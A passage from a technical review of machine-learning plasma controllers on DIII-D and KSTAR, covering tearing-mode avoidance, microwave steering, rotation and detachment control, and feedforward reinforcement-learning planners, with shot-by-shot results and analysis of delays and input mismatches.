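Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained controllers to keep the normalized pressure $\beta_N$ high while avoiding tearing modes. A separate network predicts the likelihood $T$, from 0 to 1, of tearing 25 ms ahead. The training score is $\beta_N$ if $T$ is below a threshold $k$, and $k-T$ otherwise. With $\beta_N=2$ and $T=0.4$, for example, a controller trained with $k=0.5$ scores 2, and one trained with $k=0.2$ scores −0.2.

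Each controller commanded the total beam power and the plasma's upper triangularity, which describes how far the top of its cross-section leans inwards. Triangularity requests went to the classical shape controller. The team kept the lower triangularity constant because it affects where the exhaust meets the inner wall. The PCS kept the beam torque at or below 1 N m and $q$ near the edge at about 3, to imitate conditions planned for ITER.

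In the session's earlier shots, up to 193276, either the learned controller was off or tearing began before it took over. The team then tried three values of $k$ with the same actuators:

| Shot | Threshold $k$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193277 | 0.2 | large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | 0.5 | lasted to the end of the flat-top |
| 193281 | 0.7 | lasted to the end of the flat-top, with higher predicted risk |

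The most cautious controller was the one that lost the plasma, although it seems the sensible one to start with. It often reduced the beam power, which had a fixed minimum to keep the plasma in H-mode. The predictor gave about 300 ms of warning before the disruption, and the network requested less power, but the power was already at its minimum. Seo and colleagues had not included this limit in training.

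So the clamp blocked the one response the network had learned to rely on. If training had included the limit, the network might have kept some power in reserve or made more use of triangularity. A shadow log could have shown in advance how often the requests fell below the minimum. Another option is a controller that takes the hardware limits as inputs. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes a profile controller that does this and calculates the best command within those limits every 20 ms.

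Each threshold was tested in only one shot, so the results can't establish that 0.5 is the best value. Another shot, 193282, added 1.8 megawatts of pre-programmed microwave heating. The PCS lost control of the plasma current at 3.1 seconds, for reasons that Seo and colleagues consider unrelated to the network. The predicted risk briefly exceeded the threshold and then fell while the network was in control, but the plasma eventually disrupted because its current was too low.

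### Four networks in shot 204975

Wakatsuki's controller had wider authority over heating. It requested beam power near the plasma's centre, beam power further out and microwave power, all within fixed safety limits. It was designed to follow a target for $\beta_N$ and to create internal transport barriers, layers inside the plasma that heat crosses slowly. It ran every 50 ms, although its calculations took only 0.8 ms.

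The training data came from RAPTOR, a fast physics code, rather than from DIII-D's records. A controller trained this way may learn from errors in the code's physics. One check is to test it in a second code with different assumptions, as researchers did with a similar controller for the Japanese tokamak JT-60SA.

The controller has four networks. The first identifies the state of the transport barrier and selects one of the other three to issue the requests. The requests can jump at each handover between networks, although the plasma's slow response to heating softens the effect. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* shows shot 204975 as an example of the controller in use but does not report the number of test shots or any faults. It leaves the detailed results to a separate paper by Wakatsuki.

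### More microwave sources as the risk rises

The microwave controller in PACMAN starts with very little authority and gains more as the predicted risk of tearing increases. DIII-D's microwave sources, called gyrotrons, normally drive current outside the plasma's centre to sustain a high-performance plasma, but they can also drive it at the $q=2$ surface, where the most troublesome tearing modes form. *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D* explains that the controller aims at this surface only when the risk is high, to save microwave power for other tasks.

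In the example in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, the first source switches to the $q=2$ surface when the risk exceeds 10%, the second when it exceeds 20%, and so on. In the notation used earlier, each source has its own $\lambda_i$, which changes from 0 to 1 at its threshold. The learned predictor determines only which of two prepared tasks each source performs. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues report in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* that all other actuators stayed constant in the experiments.

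The controller smooths the risk before comparing it with the thresholds. Suppose that the smoothing has a time constant of 100 ms and that the predicted risk jumps from 5% to 30% and stays there. After $t$ milliseconds the smoothed risk, in per cent, is

$$p(t)=30-25\,e^{-t/100}$$

A mirror takes about 100 ms to redirect the microwaves, so with two sources the response is as follows:

| Time after the jump | Smoothed risk | First source | Second source |
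|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 5% | normal task | normal task |
| 22 ms | 10% | starts to turn | normal task |
| 92 ms | 20% | turning | starts to turn |
| 122 ms | 23% | aimed at $q=2$ | turning |
| 192 ms | 26% | aimed at $q=2$ | aimed at $q=2$ |

If the risk rose only to 15%, the second source would never move. A single false reading of 40% lasting 10 ms would raise the smoothed risk to about 8%, and neither source would move. These safeguards also delay the response, so if the tearing mode appeared 150 ms after the jump, only one source would be in place.

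The grading limits the damage from a false alarm, but the controller still does nothing when the predictor wrongly gives a low risk. The sources may also switch back and forth between tasks. Once the microwaves have stabilised the plasma, the predicted risk falls and the sources return to their normal task, which may raise the risk again. A lower threshold for returning, such as 7%, would make this less likely.

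Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained the predictor on 6,050 DIII-D shots, of which 1,476 had tearing modes. At a threshold of 20%, it predicted most of these modes more than 500 ms in advance, long enough to turn both mirrors in the example. They then describe an experimental session of 11 shots:

| Shots | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 199597–199599 | reference shot and two more unstable shots | tearing, predicted |
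| 199600–199601 | more microwave power | stable, predicted |
| 199602–199603 | lower plasma current | tearing, not predicted |
| 199605–199607 | unstable conditions, sources redirected according to risk | high risk predicted, tearing avoided |

In the reference shot, the predictor gave at least 400 ms of warning. The two misses occurred because a different instability set off the tearing modes. The predictor could not account for this, since it had no measurements of magnetic fluctuations.

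If the first six unstable and controlled shots in this comparison (199597–199599 and 199605–199607) had been equally prone to tearing, and three of the six had been bound to tear, chance would have produced this split one time in 20. That is fairly good evidence for the controller, but all the controlled shots came at the end of the session, when the machine's condition may have changed. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) later applied an automatic detector to measurements of microwaves emitted by the plasma and found renewed tearing activity in shot 199607 at 3.4 seconds, after the initial suppression. Farre-Kaga and colleagues' database counts a tearing mode only if its magnetic signal exceeds 12 gauss for 50 ms, so the activity may have been too weak to count.

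The early shots look like a shadow stage because predictions came before control, and they would qualify as one if the predictor was running live. Farre-Kaga and colleagues write that the experiment proved the predictor's accuracy in real time, but they do not say whether the predictions for these shots were logged live or calculated afterwards. A shadow stage is therefore plausible but undocumented, as with the ELM predictor.

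### Rotation control in shot 203022

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Rohit Sonker's team gave a network control over beam power, beam torque, gas and total microwave power at once. They trained 25 models of the plasma on about 18,000 past shots and used a randomly chosen one for each simulated discharge, so that the network would not depend on the errors of a single model. They compared 13 training methods in simulation and took the most accurate to DIII-D.

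The published live test is a single shot, 203022, in which the network took over at 1.5 seconds. The target rotation fell at 3 seconds. The network responded with a little more beam power, slightly less torque and much more gas, and the rotation fell across the profile. At 4.5 seconds the target changed to a profile close to the one the plasma already had. The rotation near the core then jumped, and came back towards the target at about 5.2 seconds without help from the controller. The team looked for instabilities but found no clear cause for the jump.

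The rotation followed changes in the target but with a consistent offset. The team attributes this mainly to differences between the profiles used in training and those available live. The beams and gyrotrons also had problems during the session, which may have limited how well the network could correct the error. *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (2026) describes a microwave controller whose live tests included fault handling, which could make similar experiments less vulnerable to such problems.

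### Profiles fitted after the shot and during it

Most of these controllers learned from profiles fitted after each shot, when all the measurements were available. DIII-D's standard program for this, Zipfit, tries several fitting methods and keeps the best result. It can't run during a discharge, so a live controller has to use a faster and usually noisier estimate.

The live estimate in shot 203022 came from RTCAKENN, a group of ten neural networks that infers the profiles in about 8 ms. RTCAKENN was trained to reproduce the output of CAKE, a different offline program from Zipfit, so even a perfect reproduction would differ from Zipfit's output wherever CAKE's does.

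Abbate and colleagues had a similar mismatch in 2023. Their real-time fit forced the temperature profile to be a straight line near the core, which made the fit more accurate at the edge but less accurate in the region the controller targeted. They also trained the network on the beam power the plasma received, but during live operation they gave it the power the beam software had requested.

Training on real-time profiles would avoid the problem, but it isn't always possible. Sonker's team tried it and found the data too noisy for their plasma model to learn well. Farre-Kaga and colleagues did train their tearing predictor on RTCAKENN profiles, but their task may have been easier because the predictor only has to estimate a risk, not forecast the next profile.

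A shadow run could measure the mismatch directly. During an ordinary shot, the PCS would log the real-time profile $x_r$ and the network's command $\pi(x_r)$. After the shot, the team would fit the offline profile $x_o$ and give it to the same network. The effect of the mismatch on the command is

$$\Delta u=\pi(x_r)-\pi(x_o)$$

Suppose the real-time rotation is 42 krad/s, the offline value is 38 krad/s, and the network reduces the torque by 0.1 N m for each extra krad/s. Then $\Delta u=-0.4$ N m. If $\Delta u$ stays near −0.4 N m from shot to shot, the team can correct the bias in the input. If it fluctuates between −0.4 and +0.4 N m, the team needs to smooth the input or train the network with more noise.

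As with the observer on TCV, the comparison does not depend on what the plasma would have done under another controller, so stored real-time profiles from old shots would work nearly as well as live ones.

None of these teams has reported such a comparison. The closest is a calculation by Seo and colleagues for shot 193280, where a 10% change in the measured electron temperature changed the predicted risk by about 10%, and a 10% change in the measured electron density changed it by about 20%. This shows how sensitive the predictor is to an assumed error, but not how large the real error is.

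When Sonker's team simulated shot 203022 with smooth offline-type profiles, the network tracked its targets noticeably better than in the experiment. But the simulation also left out actuator delays and changed the targets at different times, so the improvement can't be attributed to the profiles alone. An earlier conference abstract, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation and Density Profile Control in Tokamaks*, by Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, describes the transfer from offline to live profiles as effective, while the 2026 paper gives a more detailed and less favourable account of lasting errors.

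The paper's full rotation profiles for this shot also give reason to doubt that a biased estimate explains the whole error, because they come from RTCAKENN, which supplied the network's input. If RTCAKENN had only read 4 krad/s too high, the network could still have brought that reading to the target, and the error would have appeared only in the offline fit. A lasting error in the live reading suggests that the network's response was too weak or that the actuators could not deliver what it requested. The network received the instantaneous error but not its running total, so, like the early networks on TCV, it had no integral term to remove a steady error.

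The team added random noise to the network's inputs during training, but, as with the shape networks' simulated sensors, random noise does little to prepare a network for a lasting difference between its training inputs and the real-time ones. For future work, the team suggests letting the training program use the accurate offline profiles while the network itself receives only the real-time ones. This requires both kinds of profile for the same plasmas, which shadow runs or stored measurements could provide.

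## KSTAR: learned plans run without feedback, and networks inside classical loops

In the first reinforcement-learning experiments on KSTAR, Jaemin Seo, who later led the 2024 tearing-mode experiments on DIII-D, trained a network to plan a discharge before it began. The machine then followed the plan without correcting it, so noisy live profiles were not a problem. Later KSTAR projects put networks into live feedback loops. In most of these, the network estimates a quantity that nobody can measure or calculate fast enough, and a classical controller uses the estimate to compute the command.

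### Planning a discharge in a learned simulator

The first plans were designed to bring the normalized pressure $\beta_N$ to a target. *Feedforward Beta Control In The Kstar Tokamak By Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Seo and colleagues, describes a recurrent network trained on five years of KSTAR data to simulate how the plasma responds to the actuators. Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the planner, in this simulator.

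Seo, Na and colleagues, in *Simultaneous control of multiple 0D parameters by using deep reinforcement learning*, explain the training of a planner with three targets: $\beta_N$, the value of $q$ near the edge (written $q_{95}$), and $l_i$, which measures how concentrated the current is. The planner receives the present values and the targets, then sets the plasma current, the power of three beams and five numbers that describe the plasma's shape. In the simulator, the current and shape move to their new values over one second, while the beam power changes at once. The plasma gets another second to settle before the training program calculates the score:

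$$r=-\sqrt{\frac13\sum_{i}\left(\frac{y_i-y_i^{\text{target}}}{\epsilon_i}\right)^2}$$

The scale $\epsilon_i$ is 0.1 for $\beta_N$, 0.4 for $q_{95}$ and 0.04 for $l_i$. For targets of 2.5, 4.0 and 0.85, a plasma that ends at 2.4, 4.4 and 0.87 scores −0.87. The next episode starts from that final state with new random targets. After a few hundred thousand episodes, the score stopped improving.

The planner learns to allow for delays because it is scored on the plasma after it has settled. $\beta_N$ depends partly on the current distribution, which takes about a second to respond. In the simulator, the planner therefore steered the plasma along an indirect path and let it drift onto the target, which a simple PID loop could hardly do.

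### Targets and results on the machine

In a real shot, the actuators follow the planner's output as a feedforward programme. The PCS's ordinary loops presumably still held the plasma current and shape at their planned values, but nothing corrected $\beta_N$.

Seo's doctoral thesis, *강화학습을 이용한 KSTAR 토카막 운전 궤적 설계* (2022) ("Designing KSTAR operation trajectories with reinforcement learning"), covers experiments with $\beta_N$ targets of 1.8, 2.4, 2.7 and 3.5. Its abstract reports that the plasma reached the target "within the tolerance range", but gives neither the values achieved nor the width of the range. Seo's *Machine-Learning-based 0D Parameter Control on KSTAR* reports a $\beta_N$ of about 3, but it is unclear which target this was for. It would be about 0.3 above the target of 2.7 or about 0.5 below the target of 3.5.

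*Development of an operation trajectory design algorithm* (2022) extended the method to several parameters and replaced $\beta_N$ with the related pressure measure $\beta_p$. The planner used the plasma current and shape to reach its targets. According to the thesis, the parameters reached their target values in a KSTAR experiment.

Reaching the $q_{95}$ target does little to test the learned simulator, because the toroidal field, plasma current and shape largely determine $q_{95}$, and the PCS already controls all of them. The other two targets test it more, because they depend on how well the plasma holds its heat and how the current spreads through it, which the simulator had to predict.

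### What a feedforward shot can test

Without feedback, an error in the simulator shows up directly in the result. Suppose the simulator predicts that each megawatt of heating adds 0.4 to $\beta_N$, so the plan for a target of 2.4 uses 6 megawatts. If the real plasma gains only 0.35 per megawatt, it reaches 2.1. A feedback controller with an integral term would raise the power to about 6.9 megawatts and reach 2.4, so the simulator's error would not be visible in the final pressure.

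The planner searches for commands that score well in the simulator, so it tends to find commands whose results the simulator overestimates. A planned shot that works on the machine is therefore better evidence for the simulator than equally accurate predictions of ordinary past shots, although it tests only one path through the operating range.

The shots did not test whether the planner can correct errors in real time. In training, the planner always received the simulator's own predictions, and on KSTAR it received no measurements during the shot. Given a live reading of 2.1, it might have added the right amount of power or far too much. *Plasma Control RL*, a set of slides about the 2021 work, notes that a fixed plan also can't respond to an instability.

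The thesis leaves real-time feedback to future work, and no experiment with reinforcement-learned feedback on KSTAR appears to have been published since. *Data Driven Plasma Modeling and Control* describes a later planner for several targets that ran only in a virtual KSTAR. In October 2025, Asia Business Daily's *KSTAR Begins Full-Scale Experiments in Preparation for Future Fusion Reactors* reported that the year's campaign would add AI-based real-time control, but did not name a method.

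### TorbeamNN: a passive run before feedback

Microwaves bend as they cross the plasma, so the mirror angle alone doesn't determine where they heat it. TORBEAM, a code that traces their path, takes 10 to 20 ms even in its simplified real-time version. In *TorbeamNN*, Rothstein, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate the full version. They combined plasma conditions from 336 KSTAR shots with random mirror angles and ran TORBEAM about 647,000 times for each microwave source and each of two wave polarisations.

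Each network runs in about 50 µs. A mirror starts to move about 20 ms after it receives a command, so waiting for TORBEAM could double the delay. KSTAR also lacks the live temperature profile that TORBEAM needs, so the networks use $\beta_N$ instead.

In offline tests, the networks predicted the height at which the plasma absorbs the microwaves with an average error of at most 0.2 cm. The team then ran the networks live during a shot while one mirror followed preset angles. The live predictions differed by an average of 0.44 cm from the full TORBEAM calculation, which the team ran afterwards.

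The agreement was worst in the first 3 seconds, when the reference was wrong because the offline equilibrium reconstruction had used outdated settings for the magnetic sensors. After 3 seconds, the average difference fell to 0.28 cm. Without an explanation for the early errors, the team might have spent time retraining a sound network.

Rothstein and colleagues waited until then to tune a proportional-integral feedback controller to aim the mirror. They switched it on at 5 seconds to avoid the ramp-up. From 5.1 to 15 seconds, the average error was 0.535 cm, although the mirror's other angle was changing at the same time. The experiment used the only source whose feedback steering was working. An error in TORBEAM itself would not show up in any of these figures.

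### Detachment: a fault that the log contained

Heat from the plasma's exhaust can damage the wall plates it hits. Operators can inject a gas such as nitrogen, which radiates much of the heat away before it reaches the plates. With enough gas, a cushion of neutral atoms forms and the plasma detaches from the plates. Too much gas cools the core and can end the discharge.

DivControlNN estimates the heat reaching the plates from the plasma current, density, heating power, impurity fraction and an assumed rate of diffusion. In *Latent Space Mapping*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 70,000 simulations, each of which can take hours. It reproduces their results with an error below 20% and runs in 0.235 ms on the KSTAR control system's test computer. However, the simulations assumed carbon plates and carbon impurities, while the 2024 experiments used tungsten plates and nitrogen.

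In *Detachment control in KSTAR with Tungsten divertor*, Gupta, Eldon and colleagues (2025) first ran the network passively. In shot 35854 the nitrogen followed a preset programme, and the network's estimate of the heat fell as the gas accumulated. Probes in the plates independently showed the plasma detaching. The team used the shot to measure how quickly the estimate responds to gas, so they could tune a feedback controller. The best fit had a delay of 0.54 seconds, but they thought this was too long and assumed 0.1 seconds instead.

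The impurity input was stuck at zero. The estimate had fallen only because the plasma's density had risen, and density responds slowly to gas, so the long delay may well have been real. The log showed both the stuck input and the rise in density, but the team noticed the stuck input only after the experiments. With minutes between shots, an automatic check for inputs that never change would have been more dependable than a person looking at plots.

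In shot 36161 the controller took over the nitrogen valve at 7.5 seconds. The heat estimate started from a different value than in earlier shots, so the error was large, the gas command went to its maximum and the estimate overshot its target. The plasma detached at about 9 seconds. When the target fell again, another burst of gas drove the plasma into deep detachment and the core began to radiate strongly. Between 13 and 15 seconds the target rose, but the estimate didn't follow because the valve can't remove nitrogen already in the plasma.

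Gupta and colleagues calculated that their loop could tolerate 33 ms more delay than the 0.1 seconds they assumed. The delay they measured but rejected was 436 ms longer than assumed. If that delay was real, the loop was unstable according to their linear model, even before the valve reached its limit.

Zhu and colleagues' description of the shot as successful detachment control on the first attempt is fair for the first three seconds of control, but control failed later. The shot is weak evidence that the network can work with a different impurity, though they cite it as a sign of this, because the impurity input was zero. In shot 35857, a controller that used the probes instead of the network followed its target to the end, although such probes may not survive in a reactor.

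A later system controls where the exhaust radiates most of its heat. In *Real-time feedback control of radiation front position for detachment in multi-device studies*, Byun, Chen and colleagues used ten networks to infer this position from fast radiation sensors and probes, and fed the average to a PID controller. The plasma followed targets for complete detachment in shot 37437 and partial detachment in shot 37442. Partial detachment reduced the loss of plasma performance from 11% to 7%. The valve's slow response caused a longer lag than in similar tests on DIII-D.

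### Three-dimensional fields against edge bursts

Extra coils can suppress ELMs by slightly distorting the field, but the distortion also reaches the core, where it weakens confinement and may cause a disruption. The best balance between the rows of coils depends on the plasma, and the physics code that finds it takes tens of seconds to run. In *Highest fusion performance without harmful edge energy bursts in tokamak* (2024), Kim, Shousha and colleagues trained a network on the code's results for 8,490 KSTAR plasmas. The network updates the current ratios and phases of three rows of coils every millisecond, and a filter smooths the changes to protect the coils.

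Unlike the estimators above, this network sets the coil pattern directly, with no PID controller in between. A separate rule sets the field strength by raising the coil current until the bursts stop, then lowering it until they return.

The team compared the network's output with the code's on a test discharge, then used the network in closed loop in shot 31873. The system switched on at 4.5 seconds, and the bursts stopped at 6.2 seconds. A combined measure of fusion performance fell from about 0.17 to 0.10, then recovered to 0.16 by 8.7 seconds.

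The strength rule accounts for most of the recovery. The same kind of rule raised this measure from 0.18 to 0.33 in a DIII-D shot that used a preset coil pattern and no network. The network kept the calculated core distortion, relative to the edge distortion, near or below the level for the usual hand-tuned pattern. It did this best before 6 seconds, when a large core distortion is most dangerous.

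*Overview of the KSTAR experiments and future plan* (Nam, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned classifier can now trigger the field as the plasma enters H-mode, before bursts begin. It also reports that suppression was harder to reproduce with the tungsten divertor, even after the team adapted the system to the new plasma shape.

The same coils can lower the density near the edge, and injecting gas can raise it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Control of pedestal-top electron density using RMP and gas puff at KSTAR*, trained a network to reconstruct the density profile from shots in 2022 and tested it on shots from 2023, after the change to tungsten. The median error was 1.85%. Under closed-loop control, the density typically stayed within 1.5% of its target.

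However, they had tuned the coil controller with uncalibrated density measurements. Calibrated data showed that the plasma responds 1.7 times as strongly to the coils as they had assumed, so the feedback was also 1.7 times as strong as intended. The controller tolerated the difference, but a less stable loop might not have.

### What has moved between DIII-D and KSTAR

KSTAR and DIII-D share the General Atomics control framework and also keras2c, a program that converts trained networks into C code. KSTAR used keras2c to install both TorbeamNN and DivControlNN in its PCS. PACMAN on DIII-D supports it too, though *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* warns that the converted networks use a lot of memory and that a file can't exceed about 3 MB on DIII-D.

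Control methods have also moved between DIII-D and KSTAR. Both machines use the strength rule for suppressing edge bursts, and both control detachment through the position of the radiating zone. DIII-D's network finds that zone in camera images, while KSTAR's infers it from other sensors. No trained network appears to have moved from one machine to the other.

Researchers developed a high-pressure plasma scenario on DIII-D within KSTAR's limits, then tried it on KSTAR. Nam and colleagues report that adding gas clearly lowered the pressure on KSTAR, unlike on DIII-D, and that performance recovered once the density feedback was off. A network trained only on DIII-D could therefore have learned to add gas in situations where doing so would lower the pressure on KSTAR.

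In the two passive runs, the teams logged a network's estimates and tuned the feedback controllers afterwards. These were shadow runs of an estimator, like the one on TCV. No shadow run of a learned controller on KSTAR appears to have been published. The table gives the furthest stage documented for each project.

| KSTAR project | Tests documented beforehand | Furthest documented stage |
|---|---|---|
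| Plans for $\beta_N$, 2021 | learned simulator | feedforward on the machine |
| Plans for several parameters, 2022 | learned simulator | feedforward on the machine |
| Later planner for several targets | none | simulation |
| TorbeamNN | offline, then passive during a shot | limited authority, one mirror |
| DivControlNN | offline, then passive in shot 35854 | limited authority, nitrogen valve, shot 36161 |
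| Radiating-zone networks | accuracy check, live or offline not stated | limited authority, impurity gas, shots 37437 and 37442 |
| Coil-pattern network | offline | limited authority, three rows of coils, shot 31873 |
| Density-profile network | offline, on the following year's shots | limited authority, coils and gas |
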